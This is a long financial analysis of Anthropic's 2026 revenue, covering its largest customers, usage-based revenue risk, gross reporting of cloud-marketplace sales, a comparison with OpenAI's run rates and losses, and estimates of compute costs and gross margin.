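Galileo Research reports that businesses supplied more than half of Claude Code's revenue in early 2026. That figure covers only one product, so it's compatible with businesses supplying 80% of the whole company's revenue.

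### The largest customers

The number of customers paying more than $1 million a year doubled from about 500 to more than 1,000 in the two months to April 2026. By September 30 there were more than 1,900 such customers, about 250 of whom paid more than $10 million. More than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000.

The September counts use a stricter test than the April one. In April, a customer qualified if its current spending annualized to $1 million, so a company that had spent $84,000 in its first month would count. The S-1 counts only customers that brought in $1 million over the previous twelve months. Many that passed the April test would have failed this one, so the rise from 1,000 to 1,900 understates the growth. Anthropic's September 2025 announcement also used annualized spending when it reported that the number of accounts worth more than $100,000 had grown nearly sevenfold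 in a year.

The customer counts in the S-1 also set a minimum for the revenue from the biggest accounts. About 10,000 customers paid between $100,000 and $1 million each, so together they paid less than $10 billion. The 1,900 or so customers above $1 million must therefore have paid at least $16 billion of the $26.1 billion. That $16 billion is about 45% of Anthropic's revenue for the year.

Half the companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic's charges made up less than 0.1% of those companies' expenses. Optimistic investors see a lot of room to grow. The figure does at least mean that few of these companies are near the limit of what they could afford.

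Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25%, or roughly $8.3 billion, of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. None supplied more than 10%. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through three cloud companies' marketplaces, so Anthropic must be counting the buyers on those marketplaces, not the cloud companies, as its customers.

Anthropic's revenue became less concentrated among its largest customers during the year. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, leaving 21% for the top five. For the top five's nine-month share to average 25%, it must have been about 29% in the first half.

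This suggests that the largest customers contributed heavily to the slowdown. If the top five supplied 29% of revenue in both the first and second quarters, they paid about $3.4 billion in the second and $3.6 billion in the third, an increase of 6%. Revenue from everyone else rose by 64%. The 6% is rough, because it depends on rounded percentages and on how first-half revenue was split between the two quarters. But the top five paid far less in the third quarter than the roughly $4.9 billion needed to match the company's overall growth of 47%.

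The pattern fits the Chinese press account of Meta and Microsoft turning to their own AI tools, if those two are among the five. It still leaves most of the slowdown unexplained, since even 64% is less than half the second quarter's growth rate of 144%.

### How quickly usage revenue can change

Fried notes that many customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. They can double their spending without negotiating a new contract, or cut it by telling employees to run fewer agents. On September 30, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. That equals about ten weeks of sales at September's run rate of about $71 billion. Revenue beyond that depends on customers continuing to choose Claude.

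Some customers reconsidered their spending in the spring. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported in June that some organizations had already pulled back because of usage costs. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described wider "sticker shock" and cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Both reports came out during Anthropic's fastest quarter of growth, so the cutbacks at the time were either small or outweighed by new spending. The warnings look more relevant after the third quarter, though neither source measures how much revenue Anthropic lost.

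Many customers use both Claude and OpenAI's models and shift work between them as new versions come out. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic risks losing API revenue whenever it sells an application that competes with its customers' products.

Even customers who stay with Claude soon switch to newer models. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A good new model can therefore raise sales within weeks, but if a release disappoints, Anthropic is left selling an older model to customers who are used to switching.

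New models can also reduce what customers pay for the same work. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Its token prices are 20% lower, so it presumably also uses about a quarter fewer tokens per task. Customers would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue from them to stay the same.

Rolfes thinks usage can grow faster than prices fall. He points to July data from Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and gives them access to Claude. The average price per token fell 13.6%, but token volume rose 59%, so spending rose 37%. The data cover one company for one month, and its customers are developers, who have more uses for cheap tokens than most people.

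### Retention

In June, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. Both are far below the roughly 900% in the S-1.

PitchBook acknowledged in the note that it had made its estimate without data on how particular groups of customers had changed their spending. Rolfes worried mainly that 140% was too high. He thought purchases by Amazon and Google, which also invest in Anthropic, might be inflating it, and that counting sales through cloud companies in full could hide a fall in what Anthropic kept.

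The run rates already public in June should have raised the opposite doubt, that 140% retention was too low. Anthropic's run rate had grown from $4 billion at the start of July 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. At 140% retention, the customers from July would have accounted for $5.6 billion of that, and customers who had joined in the previous eleven months for more than $41 billion. A young company can grow that way, but it would have been strange if its existing customers were just discovering agents. The S-1's figure implies that older customers supplied nearly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue.

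The 900% retention rate is strong evidence that existing customers as a group wanted much more of Claude, but weaker evidence of loyalty. For example, if ten customers each paid $1 million last year, and this year five leave and the other five pay $18 million each, retention is 900% even though half the customers have left. To judge how many customers Anthropic keeps, investors would need the share that leave each year, or the retention rate excluding increases in spending.

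The 900% rate is also almost certain to fall. The customers Anthropic had in the third quarter of 2025 paid it $1.4 billion that quarter, much of it from companies still trying Claude out. To report 900% again a year later, Anthropic would need its current customers to pay about $153 billion in a single quarter.

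## How sales through cloud companies are counted

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude alongside their own cloud services and take a share of the price. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue, including the cloud company's share. If it counted only what it keeps, the July run rate would have been about $60 billion instead of $65 billion.

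### How a customer buys Claude through a cloud company

A bank that already rents computers from Amazon can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to AI models. The charges go on the bank's Amazon bill, which presumably appeals to the bank because it doesn't have to approve and pay a new supplier. Amazon collects the money and earns a distribution fee. Sacra lists Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as the other two routes.

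Anthropic values the cloud companies for their sales networks. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relayed a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the S-1, in which Anthropic says that no single organization could easily match the networks' reach. Anthropic also warns that disputes or delays when third parties collect payments could hurt its cash flow, even though its contracts are with the customers themselves. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and third parties were responsible for collecting 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier.

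Marketplace sales grew much faster than the rest of the business until 2025. The table combines the shares from 龙 and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) with the annual revenue from Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

| Period | Reported revenue | Share through marketplaces | Marketplace sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million |
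| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | about $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

The share has barely changed since 2025, so direct sales and marketplace sales have grown at about the same pace. Amazon and Google's combined share may have fallen, because the 2025 figure covers only those two and the 2026 figure appears to include Microsoft.

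### Gross and net reporting

Under US accounting rules, when two companies are involved in a sale, the one that controls the product or service just before the customer receives it is the *principal*. It reports the full price as revenue and the other company's share as a cost, which is called gross reporting. A company that only arranges the sale is an *agent* and reports just its own share as revenue, which is called net reporting. A shop that buys shoes and resells them for $100 reports $100 of revenue, while a website that books a $100 hotel room for a $15 commission usually reports $15.

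Control is harder to judge for software than for a physical product such as shoes. Accountants look at which company is responsible for delivering the service, which one sets the price, and which one loses money if nobody buys. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), also mentions control of the client relationship. She says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and how they argue their case to the SEC.

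Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. It also has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not customers use it, and unused capacity is arguably the closest thing an AI company has to unsold stock. Anthropic's position seems stronger. The best argument against it is that the cloud company often has the older relationship with the customer and sends the bill, but a company can send bills on another's behalf without controlling what it sells.

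The public S-1 reports marketplace sales on a gross basis, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) on the day of the filing. According to 龙, Anthropic records the cloud companies' fees as an operating expense, under "sales, marketing and partnerships". Those fees came to about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of marketplace sales by Reuters' calculation.

### A $100 sale counted both ways

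Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon. Amazon's share is $16, in line with the 2025 average, and running the model costs Anthropic $40, a figure made up for this example.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Gross profit | $60 | $44 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 52% |
| Amazon's share, as a sales cost | $16 | already deducted |
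| Profit after both costs | $44 | $44 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 44% | 52% |

Anthropic makes $44 either way. Gross reporting raises revenue. It also raises gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, because Amazon's $16 is a sales cost and is subtracted only after gross margin is calculated. But it lowers operating margin, since the same $44 is a smaller share of $100 than of $84. Comparing Anthropic with a company that uses net reporting therefore makes Anthropic look better than it should on gross margin and worse than it should on operating margin.

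For the whole company, the effect depends on the share of revenue that comes through marketplaces, *s*, and the cloud companies' average fee, *f*:

net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − *s* × *f*)

With *s* at 48% and *f* at 16%, net revenue is about 7.7% lower. Reported revenue for the first half of 2026 would fall from $16.3 billion to about $15.0 billion, and July's $65 billion run rate by $5 billion. The fee is a 2025 average and may have changed since. But a person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a range of 6% to 10% for the reduction, which would put the July run rate between $58.5 billion and $61 billion. That range implies fees of about 12 to 21 cents per dollar.

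The choice of method hardly affects the growth rate. Anthropic's revenue rose 11.9-fold from 2024 to 2025, and net revenue rose 11.6-fold if the fee was 16% in both years. Since then, the marketplaces' share has been too steady for the method to make much difference.

### The dispute before the filing

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, argued in a leaked memo that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was about $8 billion too high, partly because Anthropic was "grossing up" its arrangements with Amazon and Google, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners. The S-1 figures don't support a correction that large. At 16 cents per dollar of marketplace sales, the fees on a $30 billion run rate come to about $2.3 billion. For fees alone to reach $8 billion, the cloud companies would have to keep more than half of every marketplace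 sale. The memo raised other objections too, so the $8 billion may not be all fees.

In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors and employees that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting practice and reported the full price because it was the principal in these sales. OpenAI's claim of billions was fair for the run rate, which by then was $47 billion and included about $3.6 billion in fees. It was too high for Anthropic's reported revenue, because the fees for all of 2025 were $351 million.

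The same month, PitchBook published an estimate by its analyst Rolfes that Anthropic's "real" revenue might be closer to $25 billion to $35 billion a year than to $47 billion. He deducted the cloud companies' fees and the revenue from two related parties, Amazon and Google, whose purchases might reflect their interests as shareholders as well as their need for Claude. He assumed that Amazon and Google supplied 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue.

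Taking 15% to 30% off $47 billion leaves $33 billion to $40 billion. To reach PitchBook's range, fees would have to remove another $5 billion to $8 billion, or 22 to 35 cents per dollar of marketplace sales. Reuters calculated fees of 16 cents per dollar, which would remove only $3.6 billion.

The assumption about Amazon and Google matters more, and the top of its range now looks too high. No customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the two together supplied at most 20%. About $34 billion of the $47 billion remains after both deductions if they supplied 20%, and nearly $39 billion if they supplied 10%. These figures are approximate because they apply a nine-month limit to a run rate from May. If PitchBook's 15% to 30% was meant to include marketplace sales, deducting it was a mistake, because most of the money from those sales comes from businesses with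 no stake in Anthropic.

Rolfes didn't think the adjustment undermined the company. He pointed to the number of businesses paying Anthropic over $1 million a year, which related-party accounting could not explain. But he expected the S-1 to redefine revenue once Anthropic had to follow GAAP, and it didn't. He had gone further in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, saying that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's run-rate reporting "would survive a Big Four audit". That claim remains untested because auditors don't certify run rates. But they must audit the annual accounts in an S-1, and Anthropic's report marketplace sales gross.

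An audit shows that gross reporting is allowed, but net revenue can be more useful for comparing Anthropic with companies that report net, or for valuing it as a multiple of revenue. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, accepted both methods as legitimate but advised investors to use the net figure. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, investors were paying 20.5 times the gross run rate and about 22 times the net one.

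The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic may show why the SEC accepted the method. It normally publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for a November listing means mid-December at the earliest.

### Investors who are also resellers and suppliers

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 30, 2026, according to an EconoTimes report on Amazon's accounts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March. Microsoft is also a shareholder. All three companies compete with Anthropic, but they also resell Claude, buy it for their own use or products, and rent computing capacity to Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $269 billion on that capacity.

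If Amazon invests $100 in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon gets its $100 back and reports it as cloud revenue. Anthropic's revenue doesn't change, because an investment isn't a sale and computing is a cost. This circular flow of money can inflate Amazon's sales, but it would inflate Anthropic's only if Amazon bought Claude with money it wouldn't otherwise have spent on it. That would most plausibly happen in the cloud companies' purchases for their own use, which are subject to the 10% limit on any one customer.

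Marketplace sales reflect real demand, even when a shareholder has promoted Claude to the customer. A hospital that buys Claude through Bedrock is spending its own money and can stop. Amazon does have an unusually strong reason to recommend Claude, since its stake in Anthropic matters far more to it than the fees. Amazon valued the stake at about $74 billion in April, as Fortune (2026) reported, whereas Anthropic paid Amazon and Google a combined $351 million in fees in 2025. Promotion by shareholders has probably brought Anthropic customers it would have struggled to reach alone.

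A better reason for doubt is that a company can use investors' money to charge less than its costs, and customers might buy much less at full price. That was a serious concern in 2025, when Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion and sales covered little more than a third of its operating costs. Nolan reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, when sales covered 96% of costs. They covered about 97% in the third quarter. Investors were therefore paying for very little of Anthropic's operations by the time its run rate reached $65 billion, though its suppliers may have given it favorable terms that can't be seen in these totals.

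Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past. If the targets refer to reported revenue, gross reporting makes them easier to meet, and Google can influence whether Anthropic meets them because it both resells and buys Claude.

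Amazon's older loans connect sales and financing more directly. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans that were supposed to convert into shares but didn't, because the conversion would have taken it over a 12% ownership cap. When the loans fall due, Zinner explains, Amazon can choose to be repaid by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Anthropic could then report genuine revenue from a sale but have its debt reduced instead of receiving cash to pay for the next month's computing.

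This overlap also means that Anthropic could lose sales, funding and computing capacity at the same time if Amazon or Google turned against it. Some marketplace customers would presumably buy directly from Anthropic instead, but it would still need computers to serve them. In the draft S-1, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much capacity they give it and how hard they promote Claude.

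## Anthropic's revenue compared with OpenAI's

Anthropic's run rate probably passed OpenAI's in late March 2026 and was about 60% higher than OpenAI's by the end of October. Deducting the cloud companies' fees from Anthropic's figure reduces the lead to about 50%. OpenAI's figures are less certain. It has put off its own listing until 2027, so most of its figures come from leaks, and one in September was about $20 billion too high.

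The last column of the table lowers Anthropic's run rate by 7.7%, the estimate of the cloud companies' fees from the previous section.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic ÷ OpenAI | Anthropic after fees ÷ OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | about $9 billion | about $20 billion | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Early April | over $30 billion | about $25 billion (estimate) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
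| Mid-May | over $47 billion | about $27 billion (estimate) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| July and August, as first reported | over $65 billion | over $40 billion | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| End of July, as later revised | over $65 billion | about $30 billion | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| End of September | about $71 billion | about $50 billion | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| End of October | about $81 billion | about $50 billion | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The $20 billion figure for OpenAI at the start of the year comes from *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The October figure is based on the assumption that OpenAI's run rate changed little between the end of September and the end of November, when it was again about $50 billion.

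The two spring estimates come from quarterly revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so it was about $5.7 billion in the first. Annualized, those figures are about $23 billion in mid-February and $27 billion in mid-May, which implies about $25 billion in early April. Anthropic's run rate rose from $14 billion on February 12 to over $30 billion on April 6. If it grew steadily, it passed OpenAI's in the second half of March.

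OpenAI didn't accept this at the time. In the leaked memo, its chief revenue officer subtracted $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion, which would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI at $22 billion. Deducting only the cloud companies' fees leaves Anthropic ahead, with nearly $28 billion. By May the dispute no longer affected the ranking, because a cut of the same proportion as the memo's would still have left Anthropic with about $34 billion.

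Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in reported revenue. OpenAI led in the first quarter, with about $5.7 billion to Anthropic's $4.7 billion. Anthropic led by $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion in the second quarter and by $17.0 billion to $10 billion in the third. OpenAI gave its investors its third-quarter figure on a call on November 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both companies' revenue grew by a little under half that quarter, so Anthropic's stayed at about 1.7 times OpenAI's. Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply from the previous quarter, while OpenAI's had recovered.

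### The August comparison

In August, OpenAI's run rate was reported to have passed $40 billion by the middle of the month, compared with Anthropic's $65 billion in July. The $40 billion was probably too high. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that it included money OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April. According to 鲍 in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, later investor documents put OpenAI's run rate at about $30 billion at the end of July.

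OpenAI's third-quarter sales of $10 billion fit a July run rate of $30 billion better than one of $40 billion. If each month's run rate is 12 times that month's sales, and September's was $50 billion, then a July rate of $30 billion puts August at $40 billion, a steady rise. With July at $40 billion, August would have been $30 billion, so sales would have had to fall by a quarter and then rise by two-thirds. OpenAI's run rate in mid-August was therefore probably around $35 billion, which would make Anthropic's lead wider than the higher July figure implied.

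### OpenAI's $70 billion

On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion and had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. If that had been true, OpenAI would have nearly caught up with Anthropic, whose run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September.

Nine days later the Financial Times reported that the run rate was approaching $50 billion. Technology shares fell that day. The Nasdaq lost 1.4% and Oracle, a large supplier of computing to AI companies, lost more than 5%, according to 鲍.

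Accounts differ on where the extra $20 billion came from. Sources in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) describe an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by counting sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, because investors wanted a direct comparison. The Financial Times attributed the attempt to OpenAI's investors, and a CNN source said the number did not come from the company, but Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure at an investor event. According to The Information, as relayed by Dina, one unnamed investor made the estimate after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September.

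The Information's account fits the arithmetic best. Growth of 70% to reach $50 billion implies a starting point of about $29 billion, which agrees well with the later documents. The investor may have arrived at "almost $70 billion" by applying the right growth rate to the wrong base, since 70% growth on the $40 billion reported in August gives $68 billion. That $40 billion was a mid-August figure, whereas Friar was measuring from the end of June. The accounts can be partly reconciled, because the $40 billion included some partner revenue that OpenAI no longer counts.

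Grossing up can't plausibly explain the whole $20 billion. Cloud companies keep about 16% of their Claude sales. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, $20 billion in fees would require $125 billion of partner sales a year, far more than OpenAI's entire business. The $70 billion is a poor estimate of OpenAI's run rate under Anthropic's method, though much of the coverage presents it as one.

Bloomberg reported on October 9 that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of 2026. That now looks unlikely. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below internal expectations. It would have to grow 40% in December to reach $70 billion. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception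 of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, but that can't explain the lack of growth in October.

### The two companies on one basis

Sources differ slightly on how OpenAI counts partner sales. Mills writes that OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales, whereas KSL reports that it leaves out sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. Mills is more likely to be right, because a company following GAAP would normally have to count the money it keeps from a sale.

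Under an agreement announced in April, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells on its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI can now sell through Microsoft's rivals.

On a net basis, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue falls from $17.0 billion to about $15.7 billion, or to between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion using the 6% to 10% range that Axios reported in the summer. That is still more than one and a half times OpenAI's $10 billion.

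Anthropic leads whether both companies' revenue is counted net or gross, though OpenAI's gross revenue is harder to estimate because its partner sales aren't public. Even if all of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had come through partners who kept 16%, its gross revenue would be only $11.9 billion. Those partners would have to keep 41% for OpenAI to match Anthropic.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI disappears only if one excludes all of Anthropic's marketplace sales. If 48% of third-quarter revenue came through marketplaces, as in the first half of the year, direct sales were about $8.8 billion, less than OpenAI's total. Although 鲍 describes OpenAI's figure as excluding partner sales, excluding all of Anthropic's marketplace sales would be a mistake, because Anthropic keeps 84 cents of each dollar of those sales.

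It is reasonable to add Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to OpenAI's revenue when measuring demand for the models. Those sales would have to be about $7 billion a quarter to close the gap with Anthropic. Even then, the total would measure customer spending on OpenAI's technology and would include Microsoft's money, which OpenAI can't use to cover its expenses.

The run rates are also hard to compare because OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its own. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a method that combines subscription income with a yearly projection from recent usage. This seems very similar to Anthropic's formula, but the two companies may use periods of different lengths, and when sales are rising, a shorter period gives a higher run rate. Quarterly revenue avoids this problem, so the third-quarter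 comparison deserves more weight than any row of the table.

### Consumers and businesses

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company's enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now supplied more than half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The usual contrast, that OpenAI sells to consumers and Anthropic to businesses, is therefore out of date for OpenAI. Businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

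Applying these shares to third-quarter revenue gives Anthropic about $13.6 billion from businesses and OpenAI a little over $5 billion. The estimates for consumer revenue are about $3.4 billion for Anthropic and a little under $5 billion for OpenAI. The shares are rough, and the companies may define a business customer differently, but the gaps are large enough to show that Anthropic's whole lead comes from businesses and that OpenAI still earns more from consumers.

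OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users. If they and its advertisers together brought in nearly $5 billion in the quarter, revenue was at most about $16 per paying user per month. The run rate for advertising revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion, about 6% of the total, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Anthropic's reported revenue split between usage and subscriptions includes no advertising.

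Consumer subscriptions should make OpenAI's revenue steadier, but its enterprise business, like Anthropic's, is now exposed to customers switching between models. 虎嗅 reports that GPT-6.2 had a 5.9% share of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release.

### Surveys of business customers

People often cite two market-share figures as evidence that Anthropic leads among businesses. The first, which circulated in June 2026, is that 34.4% of businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's. These numbers appear to come from the AI Index of Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software. Ramp uses records of its own customers' transactions, so the figures don't depend on anyone's memory. It has no obvious stake in either company.

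Ramp's customers are US businesses that chose a fairly new financial software company, and they probably include a larger share of startups and technology firms than the economy as a whole. Those firms are the most likely to buy Claude for programming. On the other hand, a business that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, so Ramp may miss the purchase. The same goes for OpenAI's models bought through Microsoft.

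The index also counts customers regardless of how much they spend. A firm with one $20 subscription counts the same as a firm that pays $10 million a year, and a firm that pays both companies counts for both. Anthropic could therefore be only two percentage points ahead of OpenAI in June even though its quarterly revenue was 70% higher. The mix of firms that use Ramp could easily explain the two-point gap, but not the revenue gap.

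The second figure, Claude's 54% share of the business market for AI coding, comes from a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Menlo surveyed about 500 people who make decisions about AI at US companies and put OpenAI's share at 21%. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and profits if other investors believe the figure. That doesn't make the figure false, and Anthropic's revenue since then suggests that Claude really was popular with programmers. But the survey is also a year old and predates the new models, price cuts and agents that Bloomberg credits for OpenAI's recovery, so it's weak evidence of Claude's share of coding today.

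### Operating results

The companies differ much more in profitability than in revenue. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or 109% of revenue, according to documents the Wall Street Journal saw. In the second quarter, it lost $10.1 billion, or 150% of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was positive 15%.

Both adjusted measures leave out stock-based pay. OpenAI's stock-based pay was $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界. Including it brings OpenAI's operating loss to about $13.5 billion, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's filing shows a loss of $567 million on the same basis, or about three cents for every dollar of revenue.

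Neither company's third-quarter results have been audited. Anthropic's are in an SEC filing, whereas OpenAI's come from leaked investor documents and unnamed people, so outsiders can't check what its adjusted loss excludes besides stock-based pay. But ordinary differences in definitions would not explain a gap of about $13 billion in one quarter.

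## What computing costs and what margin it leaves

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, or 57 cents for every dollar of revenue. Most of that seems to have gone to research and training new models. Running Claude for customers probably costs only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which would make gross margin, in the usual sense, around 85%. PitchBook's estimate of 44% is much lower because it counts training as a cost of serving customers.

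### Serving customers and training models

When a customer sends Claude a question, chips run a trained model to produce the answer, a process called inference. Anthropic first had to train that model by running a huge number of calculations on text and other data to set its internal values. Its researchers also use computing power for experiments, many of which presumably yield nothing useful.

Gross margin normally subtracts only the cost of serving customers from revenue, because it measures what each sale contributes toward other expenses and profit. A drug company's gross margin includes the cost of making each box of pills but leaves out research, because the company doesn't have to discover the drug again to make another box. Similarly, each request to Claude uses compute, but training a model costs the same however many people use it.

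The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a successful drug can sell for many years, while Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. If Anthropic stopped training, it would save most of its compute bill but probably lose many of its customers within a year. So although a high gross margin shows that selling more Claude is worthwhile, the margin after all compute costs is a better guide to whether the whole business is profitable.

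### How PitchBook arrived at 44%

Anthropic hadn't published a gross margin when PitchBook released its note on June 9, so Rolfes worked one out from compute costs. Anthropic had spent 71 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and projected 56 cents for the second. He treated whatever was left as gross profit:

first quarter: $1.00 − $0.71 = $0.29, a margin of 29%

second quarter: $1.00 − $0.56 = $0.44, a margin of 44%

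Anthropic's total compute expense overstates the cost of serving customers because it includes research. The filings put compute and infrastructure expense at about $3.4 billion in the first quarter, or 72 cents per dollar of revenue, and PitchBook's 71 cents was almost certainly the same total. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half went to research and development and less than a third, by the filing's estimate, went to serving customers. A third of $8.9 billion is about $3.0 billion, or 18% of first-half revenue, so gross margin was above 82% if compute is the only cost of serving customers.

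Rolfes repeated the 44% in his later interview with Morningstar and said Anthropic needed about 70% to meet its long-term commitments. He also said that nobody outside the company knew what it cost Anthropic to provide the service, which was true and should have made him less confident in the 44%. His interviewer pointed out that Microsoft and the software company ServiceNow have gross margins near 70%. But those margins exclude research costs, so they aren't comparable with a figure that includes training. Measured the same way, Anthropic's margin was probably already higher than theirs.

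### Estimates from SemiAnalysis and the S-1

SemiAnalysis, which sells its financial models to investors, builds its estimates from the bottom up, by product, price tier and type of customer (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). In August, 吕 reported that the firm put Anthropic's overall gross margin in the mid-60s percent. The same article put the margin on inference alone at 70% to 85%, up from 38% a year earlier.

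According to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, SemiAnalysis's analysts used an inference margin of 85% after the S-1 came out. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo drew the same number from the filing. This margin fits Downing's account well. At 85%, serving customers would have cost $2.4 billion in the first half, or 27% of the compute bill.

| Estimate | Margin | Costs it appears to count |
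|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, June 2026, for the second quarter | 44% | All compute |
| SemiAnalysis, reported by 吕 in August 2026 | mid-60s | Not stated |
| SemiAnalysis, October 2026, "inference margin" | 85% | Compute that serves customers |
| SemiAnalysis, October 2026, "compute margin" | 41% | All compute |

许 warns readers not to substitute one of SemiAnalysis's measures for another. The firm's 41% and 85% don't conflict, because they measure different things about the same company. Its mid-60s figure is harder to reconcile with the 85%. Adding the cloud companies' fees to the cost of serving customers would lower 85% to about 77%, and the compute that Anthropic gives to free users might account for some of the remaining gap. SemiAnalysis's summer estimate may also have been too low.

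Anthropic doesn't seem to report a gross margin in the standard form. Its $17.5 billion in total operating expenses for the third quarter equals its revenue plus its operating loss, so that total includes all of its operating costs. Sacra cautions that the ratio of revenue to compute doesn't establish a gross margin. The 85% figure therefore depends on how Anthropic divides its compute between customers and research, which requires some judgment. A company can use the same chips to serve customers during busy hours and run experiments at night. If it assigns the idle time to research, its gross margin looks higher.

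Some of PitchBook's other estimates could be right only if that division were very wrong. PitchBook suggested that heavy API customers might yield a margin of only 15% to 25%, and light subscribers more than 60%. Usage fees make up 79% of Anthropic's revenue. Even if subscriptions cost nothing to serve, usage-based sales would need a margin of 81% for the overall margin to reach 85%.

### Compute costs and operating results by quarter

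Compute and infrastructure expense rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, while revenue rose by 1,206%. Most of the quarterly figures below come from the filings as reported by Sacra, Rijo and Nolan, but the first-quarter compute expense and operating loss are calculated by subtraction.

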